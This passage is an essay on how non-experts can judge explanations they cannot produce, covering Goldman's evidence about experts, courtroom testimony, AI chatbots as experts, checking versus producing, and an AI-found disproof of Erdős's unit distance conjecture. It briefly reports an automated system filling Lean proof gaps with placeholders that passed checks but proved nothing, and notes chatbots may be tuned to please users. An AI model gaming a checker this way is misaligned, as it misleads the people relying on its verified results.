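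Evaluation also depends on who knows the explanation. A locksmith can use what he knows about a lock to open a door, but his knowledge doesn't help the customer notice when he is wrong. For that, the customer needs either part of the explanation or evidence about the locksmith.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence a novice could have when two apparent experts contradict each other and the novice has no time to become an expert.

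A novice can rarely judge experts' arguments directly, because they rest largely on what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, which the novice isn't in a position to know are true. But if one expert rebuts everything the other says and is never rebutted, the novice has some evidence that this expert knows more. A quick, smooth reply may also suggest that an expert has considered the objection before, though Goldman puts little weight on smoothness because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too. Counting rebuttals is unreliable as well, because a novice can't tell a real rebuttal from something that only sounds like one.

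**Agreement from other experts.** Ten experts seem better than one, but not if nine of them repeat whatever the tenth says. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem. The support that expert X's belief in a hypothesis H gives to H depends on the ratio

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply this by another ratio:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

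Suppose X believes H 80% of the time when H is true and 20% of the time when H is false. The ratio of these rates is 4, so a novice who gave H a 50% chance should raise that to 80% on learning that X believes it. If Y is just as reliable and reached the same view independently, the two ratios multiply to 16 and the novice should move to about 94%. But if Y always copies X, the second ratio is 1 and the novice should stay at 80%. The same holds if Y copies X only some of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to copy X when X is right than when X is wrong.

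Y's agreement with X adds evidence if Y might have disagreed had X been wrong. This can hold even after Y has studied X's reasons. An expert who looks for objections to those reasons and finds that the objections fail had a chance to catch a mistake. A small group of independent experts can therefore outweigh a large group of followers, but a novice often can't tell the two groups apart.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can provide evidence through their choice of whom to follow. If a hundred nurses in a hospital all take their own children to the same doctor, their opinions about any particular illness may just repeat the doctor's, but their choice of this doctor is evidence about the doctor. Goldman's calculation assumes that the reliability of the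 person being followed is already known, but a novice usually doesn't know it.

**Credentials.** Goldman treats degrees, licences and ratings by other experts as a form of agreement. An examiner passes students who have mastered the methods and facts the examiner considers basic, so a credential is no more reliable than the field that grants it, and this would be as true of a diploma in astrology as of any other. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but much less demonstrable expertise.

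For a novice choosing between two experts, evidence of their interests and biases is often the easiest to get. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap might exist because companies pay for studies of drugs that already look promising. Such evidence is little use when both experts have something to gain. It also doesn't reveal a bias that a whole field shares, for example when researchers exaggerate the strength of their results to attract funding. The agreement of other experts is then misleading too, and the novice has no obvious way to find out.

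Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can use it even if they couldn't judge the expert's answers when they were given, because some answers become easier to check later. In 2001, only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can check by looking at the sky. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have said what was wrong with the engine can tell that it now starts. Lucky guesses are unlikely when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of all those available. Once novices have confirmed a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts trained or recommend, which gives credentials a firmer basis.

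Novices often can't get an expert's track record, and in some fields nobody can. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts have much the same biases. This suggests that credentials without a track record are weak evidence in fields where experts rarely find out whether they were right. It doesn't undermine trust in astronomers' eclipse predictions, which can be checked.

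A novice who uses a track record to judge an expert's explanations faces a further problem, because track records mostly consist of answers and results. A mechanic who always fixes the car may still have a wrong theory of why the repair works, just as Newton had the right answer about the dice for the wrong reason. Traditional healers could build an excellent record with a herb that worked, even though their theory about spirits didn't explain why it did. A good record is evidence for an expert's explanations only to the extent that the expert needed correct explanations to achieve it. An engineer who designs new kinds of bridge probably needs them, but someone who repeats a remedy that has always worked may not.

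### Judges and juries

Courts face this problem every day. In 1901 Learned Hand, later one of the best-known American judges, asked how a jury could judge between two statements that both rested on experience unlike its own. Judges have the same difficulty. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes one who called judges "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses".

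The strongest case against having non-experts settle scientific disputes in court is Brewer's *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998). Brewer asks readers to imagine two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody would settle the matter by having twelve non-mathematicians listen to both groups and vote, but courts handle scientific evidence in a disturbingly similar way.

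Brewer argues that people must understand the aims and methods of science to choose between competing scientific experts in a way that isn't arbitrary. Judges and jurors mostly don't, he says, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour. In his view, a choice made this way is arbitrary with respect to the truth, and a verdict that depends heavily on it is often arbitrary too and so lacks legal justification. He thinks this violates intellectual due process, his name for a requirement of fairness to which legal systems are already committed.

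Goldman's five kinds of evidence are a partial reply. A juror who notices that one expert never answers the other's objections has a reason that isn't arbitrary, and even weak evidence can be better than guessing. But a trial is close to the worst setting for using such evidence. Each side hires its own witness, and no competent lawyer hires one without credentials, so credentials rarely separate the two. Lawyers also select and coach witnesses for their manner, and Goldman notes Brewer's warning that demeanour is especially unreliable where people pay well for it. Both witnesses usually receive a fee, and *Trials & tribulations* quotes the US Supreme Court's remark in 1858 that opposite opinions from professed experts "may be obtained in any amount". Jurors also can't look up a witness's track record themselves. Brewer's conclusion is therefore much more convincing for jurors than for a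 patient, who can ask around and come back later.

Research on judges supports his claim that they lack the necessary understanding. Jones and Haga cite a survey in which most judges couldn't explain key scientific concepts well enough to spot flawed testimony, although many accepted that keeping it out was their job. In another study they cite, only 17% of judges would have admitted scientifically valid testimony. Judges leaned towards valid testimony if they had some scientific training and towards flawed testimony if they had none.

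That last result also suggests a remedy, because the training was modest, in some cases a single course. Beecher-Monas (2000), in *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process*, thinks that many judges ignore the science when they decide what evidence to admit, and offers them a primer on assessing it, which would move them some way towards evaluating it directly. Faigman, in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, would instead bring peer review into the courts. Judges would still have to take someone's word, but reviewers hired by neither side would be more independent than the witnesses and better placed to disagree, so on Goldman's calculation their agreement would be worth more.

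### When the expert is an AI system

Like an expert witness, a chatbot is articulate and has an answer to every objection, and most people who consult it can't check much of what it tells them. Some of Goldman's five kinds of evidence are much more useful than others for judging a chatbot.

The way a language model argues is weak evidence of whether it is right. Human experts usually speak easily about a subject because they have worked on it for years, and when the conversation moves to another subject, they tend to hesitate in a way listeners can notice. A language model writes equally smooth prose about subjects it handles well and subjects it handles badly. Keil found that children learn to sense that nobody could be an expert on dogs with red collars, but this skill doesn't help them with a chatbot, which may well give an explanation when asked why such dogs behave as they do.

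Agreement between systems loses some of its value, depending on what they have in common. Two models that learned from largely the same text are likely to share some mistakes. In the earlier example, one source's opinion moved the novice from 50% to 80%. Suppose, for illustration, that a second system agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The second ratio is then 1.5 instead of 4, and the novice should move to about 86%, whereas two independent experts would have justified 94%. Asking the same model the same question again adds even less. Disagreement is still useful, because if two systems contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, whatever they learned from.

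An AI system's nearest equivalent to a credential is its score on an exam or benchmark. When a person passes an exam in medicine, others can reasonably infer that they can also do related things the exam didn't cover, because people generally learn those things together. That inference is less reliable for a machine that learned in a different way. Most of these tests grade answers rather than explanations, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the system's explanations are good.

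The interests of the company that built a chatbot still matter when deciding whether to believe it. A user can reasonably discount a chatbot's praise of its maker's products. An interest that all the companies share, such as wanting users to enjoy the answers and come back, is harder to allow for. This is Goldman's problem of a bias across a whole field, which users can't detect by comparing one company's system with another's.

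Of the cues people use to decide whom to believe, track record carries over best to AI systems, and it is easier to establish for them than for people. A juror can't find out how often a witness has been right, but anyone can ask a chatbot a hundred questions and check the answers once the facts are known. The record has to come from the same subject, because a system can sound just as fluent on subjects where it is unreliable. It also has to come from the same version of the system, and companies replace versions often.

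A record of correct answers doesn't show that the explanations are correct. Truong and colleagues worry that people who find an AI system's explanations convincing will start asking for fewer of them, and so will accept spurious ones on trust. Asking a what-if question guards against this a little, provided the user can observe the outcome. Someone who asks why their bread didn't rise can ask what would happen with warmer water, then bake another loaf that way to check the answer.

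## Why checking can be easier than producing

If a chatbot says a loaf stayed flat because the water was too cold, its explanation predicts that a loaf made with warmer water will rise. Someone can test that by baking a second loaf, without knowing any chemistry. To work out the cause alone, they would have had to consider the yeast, the flour, the salt, the kneading and anything else that might matter. The most optimistic view of whether people can evaluate explanations they can't produce starts from this difference.

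The argument has three premises. First, finding an explanation requires searching through many possibilities, while checking one does not. Second, a good explanation carries a *certificate*, extra information that makes an answer quick to check even when it was slow to find. Third, the person who receives the explanation can run the check. If all three are true, people can directly evaluate explanations they would never have found.

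### Colouring a map

Suppose a map has 20 regions, and the task is to colour it with three colours so that neighbouring regions always differ. There are 3^20 ways to assign the colours, or about 3.5 billion. Someone who tried one every second would need about 110 years to try them all. But even a child can check a finished colouring by looking at each border to see whether the colours on its two sides differ. A map of 20 regions has at most 54 pairs of neighbours, so this takes a few minutes.

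The search doesn't require trying all 3.5 billion colourings. A person with a pencil can colour one region, work outwards and backtrack when stuck, which skips nearly all of them. But on larger maps the search can take impractically long even with the best known methods, while the number of borders to check grows only in proportion to the number of regions.

Somebody who says that a map has no such colouring can sometimes prove it quickly. The map of the United States, for example, has none because of Nevada. Five states surround Nevada in a ring, each bordering the next. Once Nevada has a colour, the ring has to alternate between the other two, which is impossible with five states. This proof is also an explanation, because the obstacle would disappear if the ring had six states.

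Other maps cannot be coloured for reasons that involve the whole map. No known type of certificate is short for every map that cannot be coloured, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The alternative is a complete record of the failed search, but checking it may take nearly as long as the search did.

A single failure is enough to reject an explanation, as with the uncut key, just as one bad border is enough to reject a colouring. But accepting an explanation as the right one means believing that no rival fits the facts better, which is a claim like "no colouring exists". A certificate for an answer may also explain nothing. For example, a finished colouring proves that the map has one without showing why.

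### P versus NP

Computer scientists study a formal version of the gap between finding and checking. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check that quickly. NP includes the problems of deciding whether a map has a three-colouring and whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given number of lines. Every problem in P is also in NP, and nearly all experts believe that NP contains problems that P doesn't, but nobody has proved it.

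Researchers who train language models often cite the idea that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) says that if P and NP differ, there must be problems whose answers are harder to generate than to verify. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls generating a solution "provably harder" for many problems, which assumes that P and NP differ, though no one has proved it.

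Even a proof that P and NP differ would imply little about human judgement. The proof would concern how the work grows in the worst case as problems get larger, so it would imply nothing about a particular map of 20 regions. A check can count as fast in this theory and still take longer than a lifetime. The theory also assumes a checker who never gets bored or misses a border. Most importantly, a problem belongs to NP only if there is a fixed standard for what counts as a certificate, and no such standard exists for "Why did the bridge fall?" If P and NP turned out to be the same, people might still find checking much easier than searching, because a method that counts as fast in theory could be far too slow in practice.

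### Where the premises fail

Checking an explanation often takes some search. An engineer who reads that a corroded bolt brought down a bridge has to ask what else could have caused the collapse, and someone reading a proof has to look for any case the author missed. This search is usually narrower than the search for the explanation itself, because it starts from a definite claim. How much narrower depends on how readily the reader thinks of rival explanations, and a novice may not think of any.

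Many explanations also lack a complete certificate, meaning evidence that would prove them correct. If an engineer blames a bridge's collapse on a faulty bolt, nobody can rerun the collapse with a sound bolt. The engineer can offer a photograph of the bolt, a laboratory test of the steel and a calculation of the load, and different people can check each of these. They must still judge whether the evidence together explains the collapse. Partial certificates like these can be enough, however, because evaluating an explanation only requires doing better than guessing.

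The least secure premise is that people can run the check. Many of Lawson's volunteers chose a wrong picture of a bicycle chain although they knew enough to reject it. People are more likely to run a check when it takes little effort, which researchers have tested by giving people an AI system's advice about mazes. Other checks use concepts that people have never learned, and they can't run those however hard they try at the time.

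### Three kinds of gap

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three gaps between generating and verifying. The *computational* gap arises when producing an answer takes search that checking it doesn't, as in map colouring. The *factual* gap is between recalling and recognising, so a person who can't name the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list. The *aesthetic* gap is between recognising a great story and being able to write one.

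A person who picks out Canberra relies on having met the fact before, without a certificate to check, which makes recognition fallible. Davidson and colleagues trained eight language models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could supply the answers themselves, and they retained the first ability better than the second when training moved on to other facts. But when the experimenters replaced an answer with a new one, the models gave the new answer while still accepting the old one as correct. Human memory may not work the same way, but people can also mistake a familiar statement for a true one.

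If nine in ten of the statements a judge sees are true, a judge who accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so Davidson and colleagues subtract the score this strategy would get. By the same reasoning, a patient who believes everything a good doctor says will seldom be wrong but isn't evaluating anything. Judging is also harder when the false answers are plausible, since "London" is harder to reject than "Banana" as the capital of France.

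Motwani and colleagues tested the aesthetic gap by having small language models write several stories and pick their own favourite by comparing them in pairs. A stronger model preferred these favourites to single attempts more than half the time, and more often when the small models had more stories to choose from. The weak point is the stronger model's judgement, which can't be checked against an independent test of a story's quality because none exists.

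All three gaps appear in explanations of why something happens. Someone might recognise which way the springs in a lock push without being able to recall it. Working out that an uncut key ought to open every lock is a small computation. The sense that an explanation is illuminating is closest to an aesthetic judgement, and people overrate their own understanding, which is a reason not to rely on that sense. The computational gap best supports the optimistic argument, but it covers only drawing consequences from an explanation. Someone still has to look inside a particular drawer's lock to learn whether it is a pin lock or a wafer lock.

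### When groups adopt the right answer

Psychologists have tested whether people recognise correct answers by putting them in groups where only some members have one. In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions under which a correct answer is *demonstrable*, so that a group will adopt it if any member proposes it. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, summarise them:

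1. The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for reaching the answer.
2. There is enough information to deduce the answer within that system.
3. At least one member knows the answer and is willing and able to demonstrate it.
4. The other members can recognise a correct answer when they see one.

The last condition assumes the ability in question, so the list isn't evidence that people have it. The evidence comes from how groups behave. On algebra problems and on puzzles whose answers are obvious once stated, a group will adopt the right answer if one member has it. On vocabulary, general knowledge and analogies, two members need to have it. In mock juries, the larger faction tends to win.

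This pattern fits the difference between computational and factual gaps. Anyone can check the solution to an equation by substituting it into the equation. The group can't check the meaning of a rare word this way, so it waits for a second member to agree, which is indirect evidence.

Explaining something is more like another of Laughlin's tasks. An experimenter chooses a secret rule about playing cards, such as "diamonds", and lays down a card that obeys it, say the four of diamonds. The group proposes a rule and plays a card to test it. If they guess "fours" and play the four of spades, they learn that the guess was wrong, because the card isn't a diamond. Members can show each other whether a rule fits the cards so far, but not which of several fitting rules is right, and Levine and Smith report that they often decide by how many members favour each. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead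 (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared groups of four with four people working separately. The groups did as well as the second-best individual at reaching correct rules, and as well as the best individual at rejecting rules that the evidence had ruled out. So the groups were somewhat better at rejecting wrong rules than at recognising the right one.

A puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason gives the most striking contrast between groups and individuals. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side? Most people choose the A alone, or the A and the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could break it.

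In a study of this task by David Moshman and Molly Geil, about 9% of students working alone got it right, compared with about 75% of groups of five or six. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) cites the study as evidence that good arguments convince people. But if 9% of people find the answer alone, only about 40% of such groups would include anyone who had it. Many of the groups must therefore have produced the answer while they talked, as well as evaluating it.

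All these tasks are short, and the members start out roughly equal. Bonner, Shannahan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Organization Science* that demonstrability, as researchers have defined it, is less suited to lasting teams with uneven expertise and complicated work. Most teams that divide an explanation among their members are of this kind.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Trouche and colleagues compared how the same people produced and evaluated reasons. Participants solved five short logic problems and gave a reason for each answer. They then saw the problems again, with answers and reasons that supposedly came from other people. On one problem, the experimenters attributed a different answer to the participant and presented the participant's real answer and reason as someone else's.

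About half the participants noticed that the argument was their own. Of those who didn't, 56% rejected it in the first experiment and 58% in the second. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often (66% and 69%) than their arguments for right ones (41% and 43%).

The overall rejection rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because some people may have just stuck with the answer they thought they had given. That can't easily explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, which is the more important finding. With good and bad arguments weighted equally, these participants judged about 62% of them correctly in the first experiment and 63% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also the weaker half, since people who had solved the problem were more likely to notice the swap.

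In the second experiment, participants gave a quick answer and then justified it. Most kept their answer, and participants were not significantly more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. A few minutes later, they judged the same reasons more accurately when they thought the reasons were someone else's. Trouche and colleagues use the term *selective laziness* for people's tendency to scrutinise arguments more closely when they disagree with the conclusion.

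This supports the optimistic argument, because it is evidence that people can evaluate explanations better than they produce them. But the participants who failed at first had mostly been careless. They had all the concepts they needed, whereas a patient listening to a specialist may lack them.

Mercier and Sperber (2019) report that people gave equally strong arguments similar ratings whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. They compare this to a proof, which convinces a competent audience even if a scoundrel wrote it. Tešić and Hahn found that an explainer's reliability mattered, but they measured belief in a claim, which can reasonably depend on the speaker as well as the argument. The comparison with a proof also assumes that the audience is competent to judge the argument.

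### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. Erdős rescaled the grid to get *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give essentially more pairs.

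OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the proof gives arrangements of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. Nine outside mathematicians published their own account the same day. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified proof, followed by a signed comment from each of them.

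The idea is to find many steps of length 1, and a set of points where taking one of these steps from a point often leads to another point in the set. Erdős's grid uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The new proof uses a sequence of more complicated number systems, with a number *f* measuring the complexity of each. For fixed constants A > B > 1, each system yields a set with at most B^*f* points and at least A^*f*/2 unit distances. If one of these sets has *n* points, it therefore has at least ½*n*^(log A/log B) unit distances. That exponent is above 1 and doesn't shrink as *f* grows.

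Anyone who remembers logarithms can check the last step, but checking that suitable number systems exist requires algebraic number theory. Victor Wang, one of the nine, puts the required background at the first or second semester of a graduate course. He adds that the proof's brevity helped, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one.

Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI staff asked to check the proof, knew little about the problem but was familiar with the number theory, and soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar had never heard of the problem. So the checkers needed experience only with the tools, not with the problem itself. Timothy Gowers, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had thought a little about the problem but says he lacks the background to assess the disproof in detail.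 He can follow the first steps and would have recommended the paper to a leading journal, but he evaluates the rest partly indirectly, by relying on colleagues who understand it.

Confirming that the proof was correct did not settle how much it explained. Thomas Bloom asks in his comment whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better, and answers with "a moderated yes". The proof reveals an unexpected role for number theory but introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

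One correct proof can't show how good the checkers are at catching wrong ones. Wood points out that the episode leaves out the times AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof, and expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people than to be right. Using a computer to check the proof didn't remove the need for experts either. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes an attempt to automatically translate the disproof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory, and the automated system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the program's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a translation by assuming the two deepest results without proof.

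### How near the checkers were to finding it

The disproof had escaped mathematicians for 80 years, but Wood argues in her comment in Alon and colleagues that the experts who checked it could have produced one themselves. If somebody had assembled them a month earlier and asked for a counterexample, she argues, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's, but nobody had a reason to do so. Bloom similarly thinks the discovery needed an unlikely combination: a good mathematician who spent serious time on the problem, tried to disprove what Erdős believed, thought other number systems worth exploring and knew the relevant theory.

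Jacob Tsimerman's experience is some evidence against Wood's view. He had looked for a counterexample using number systems and failed. He had thought of systems of growing complexity but found them hard to reason about, and he warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was. However, he worked only briefly and without the rest of the group.

A second AI system also got close. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a run on the same problem that used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access and reached the same central approach after 15 rounds of exploration. This suggests that a persistent search could find the idea, though the people who started the run already knew there was something to find.

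The mathematicians' improvements to the proof are better evidence of their ability. Will Sawin saw that a single prime number could replace the many that the model had used, and the published version is simpler and more general as a result. People who can improve an explanation this way within weeks are close to being able to produce one.

Gowers suggests measuring that distance by the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct the proof, an idea he has discussed with his research group. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the proof's difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possible series. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and the second to generalise the standard construction. Sawin proposed a third, about using number systems of increasing complexity,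 which he thought would help a lot but probably not be enough. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short for experts who already know algebraic number theory. For anyone else, the hints would also have to cover the material in the graduate course.

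## Why judging may take the skill that producing takes

The mathematicians who checked the unit distance disproof had spent years learning number theory, and finding the disproof would have taken mostly the same knowledge. A sceptic about the optimistic argument would call this normal, because a person can notice that a step is wrong or missing only if they know what should have been there, and someone who knows that could have supplied the step. On this view, checking looks easy only to people who have already learned the subject.

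The flawed proof that the square root of 8 is irrational is a good example of this. A student who misses the error doesn't know one fact about divisibility, and can't be relied on to write a sound proof either.

Producing an explanation takes both knowledge and search. The optimist points out that checking one avoids most of the search, and the sceptic replies that it still requires knowledge. Both can be right about the same explanation. The sceptic's conclusion that people can't evaluate explanations they can't produce depends on the stronger claim that judging takes *all* the knowledge that producing takes. The cylinder lock is a counterexample, since an uncut key is enough to refute the neighbour's account. But that test works because the false account conflicts with something familiar. The sceptic's argument is strongest when there is no such conflict, as when an explanation omits a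 step or is false but agrees with everyday experience.

### Kruger and Dunning's version

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) gives the best-known version of this argument. Its main example is that the knowledge needed to write a grammatical sentence is the same knowledge needed to recognise one. A person who lacks it therefore makes mistakes and can't see them, which the paper calls a dual burden. Across tests of humour, logic and grammar, Cornell students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd.

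That famous result concerns how people judge themselves, but a less famous part of the paper tested how well they judge others. Some weeks after a 20-question grammar test, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back and marked five other students' tests, estimating how many answers each student had got right. The top group's estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, and the bottom group's had 0.37. Random estimates would have had an average correlation of about zero. The bottom group was off by about 3.5 questions per test and the top group by about 1.8. So people who were bad at grammar were worse judges of it, but they apparently did better than guessing.

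In another experiment, 140 students solved ten puzzles like Wason's four-card problem. Those in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 of them on average and believed they had solved 5.5. Half of all the students then spent about ten minutes with a training packet on how to test the rules in such puzzles, while the rest did something unrelated. Everyone then marked each of their own answers as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, trained students judged 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, while untrained students judged only 3.5 accurately. The untrained students did worse than the 5 expected from guessing because they mistook their own consistent errors for right answers.

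This is the best evidence for the shared-skill argument, because the experimenters changed students' skill and the students' judgement changed with it. However, the students judged choices of cards with no reasons attached, which is harder than judging an argument. The packet was also an explanation, and students who had solved almost none of the puzzles could follow it in ten minutes and then use it to evaluate answers.

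Kruger and Dunning don't apply their argument to everything. Basketball coaches can judge a dunk that they couldn't perform, and art appraisers know that they lack the calligrapher's steady hand. Performing in these cases takes something besides knowledge. Explaining mostly takes only knowledge, so the argument should apply to explanations. People also rarely overrate themselves when they have no idea how to begin a task, such as translating Slovenian proverbs.

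### How much of the pattern is statistical

Suppose every student guesses that they are at the 62nd percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, will overestimate themselves by 50 points. The top quarter, who average about the 88th, will underestimate themselves by 26. This looks much like Kruger and Dunning's data, yet nobody in the example has more insight than anyone else.

The psychologists Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller raised an objection of this kind in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). Their objection rests on people's general tendency to rate themselves above average, together with regression to the mean. Test scores depend partly on luck, so the lowest-scoring group includes people who scored below their actual ability, which makes their estimates of themselves look too high.

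In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid the problem. They measured the skill of 151 students and graduates with 48 visual puzzles, then used 90 other puzzles to measure how well the same people judged their own answers. Each puzzle offered two possible solutions. In the second set, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4.

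The analysis uses d′ to measure how well a person tells the right solution from the wrong one, and meta-d′ to measure how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the value of d′ that would produce those confidence ratings if the person had perfect insight, so the ratio meta-d′/d′ shows how much of the available information someone uses when judging their own answers.

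Weak performers had a lower meta-d′, but their ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was no worse than anyone else's. They were also, appropriately, less confident than strong performers. Their overestimation came overwhelmingly from their low scores, and McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the well-known pattern of weak performers overestimating themselves is a statistical artefact.

Part of this result still supports the sceptic. Weak performers had less information for judging their answers, although they used it as well as other people did. They lacked knowledge of the task rather than a separate talent for self-criticism, and that is enough to support the shared-skill argument.

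Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated the grammar and logic tests with about 3,500 people each. They modelled each person as having some probability ε of being wrong about whether an answer was correct. In one version of the model, ε was the same for everyone. In the other, it fell as scores rose:

ε = ε₀ − α × (share of questions answered correctly).

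The second version fitted better in both studies. For grammar, the best fit had ε₀ = 0.45 and α = 0.1, so someone who got everything wrong would misjudge 45% of their answers and someone with a perfect score would misjudge 35%. For logic, the rate fell from 50%, which is what guessing would give, to 35%. These rates are rough because they are estimated from only one estimate of the total score per person, but they suggest that skill modestly improves judgement.

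Researchers still disagree about overconfidence. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, cites a study that sorted economics students by their earlier grades, which avoids much of the regression problem, and found the effect reduced but still present. Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, argue that overconfidence is an honest signal of ability, because abler people can better bear its consequences. According to the University of Bath, they find that the ablest people are the most overconfident after accounting for randomness in the scores. Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, had 383 students judge each of their answers on an English test, and found that low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers.

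These results are partly about different questions. A person can be too confident overall and still be more confident when right than when wrong. For evaluating explanations, this ability to tell when one is right matters more than the overall level of confidence, and most of the evidence indicates that people who know less are worse at it.

### Looking for errors in proofs and papers

Asking people to rate themselves tests only indirectly whether they can spot mistakes. Several researchers have tested this directly by giving people flawed material.

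Annie and John Selden asked eight mathematics undergraduates to read four arguments for the claim that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Only one was a valid proof. Another in effect started from n = 3m and worked out that n² = 9m², which proves only that if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n². At first, the students judged the arguments correctly a little under half the time. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, and rejecting every argument would have been right three times in four. The interviewer then had the students reread the arguments and answer questions about them, without teaching them any mathematics. By the end, about four in five of their judgements were correct. These figures are rough because there were only 32 judgements, but the improvement was large.

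Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eye movements of 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians as they judged short arguments of this kind. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as the formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, probably to work out the unstated reason for moving from one line to the next. Supplying that reason means producing a small part of the argument, which supports the sceptic. But the mathematicians did not all agree on which arguments were valid, so being able to produce proofs doesn't guarantee judging someone else's correctly.

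Reviewers for medical journals miss most of the errors planted in papers to test them. Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ* put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a review found two on average. Sara Schroter and colleagues later ran a similar trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers, each with nine major errors added. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about seven errors in ten. Reviewers had to name the errors themselves, so there is no exact chance level, but they did better than guessing, because someone who wrote down criticisms at random would find very few.

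Some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported, since a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. Even so, many reviewers do the kind of research they review, and presumably know how to run a trial. If they have the skill to produce such research and still miss most of the errors, that skill isn't enough for good evaluation.

### A false explanation that agrees with experience

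*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports an experiment on people at the other end of the range, who knew very little physics. The 149 participants were trainee primary teachers, most of whom had dropped physics three years before leaving school. Each watched one of two short videos about force. The paper describes the videos as nearly identical in design, with the same speaker and the same example of a golf ball that rolls to a stop. In the correct version, friction slows the ball, while in the false one the ball carries a store of force and stops when that runs out.

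Both groups were equally convinced that their video was correct and clear and that they had understood it. On a scale where 1 is the strongest belief and 5 the weakest, the group with the false video averaged 1.66 and the other group 1.71. The false-video group's score for misconceptions rose from 0.34 to 0.65 out of 1, while the other group's barely moved. Nobody asked the students to look for errors, so the study has neither a detection rate nor a chance level to compare it with. But if many students had sensed that something was wrong with the false video, that group should have been less convinced. The students may also have trusted the video because researchers showed it to them.

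The what-if question that worked on the lock works badly here. Golf balls eventually stop, and so do bicycles when the rider stops pedalling, so everyday experience seems to confirm the false account. A student might ask why the ball rolls further on ice than on grass, but a defender of stored force can answer that grass uses up the force faster. To refute that answer, the student needs to know that a moving object with no force on it keeps moving, which is what the correct video teaches.

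Dunning reports a similar case with money. When asked what £100 becomes after 20 years at 5% compound interest, some people answer £200 because they add £5 a year. The right answer is £265. People who use this wrong method are quite confident, while people with no method are more aware that they don't know. Having a wrong method can therefore make people worse at evaluation than having none.

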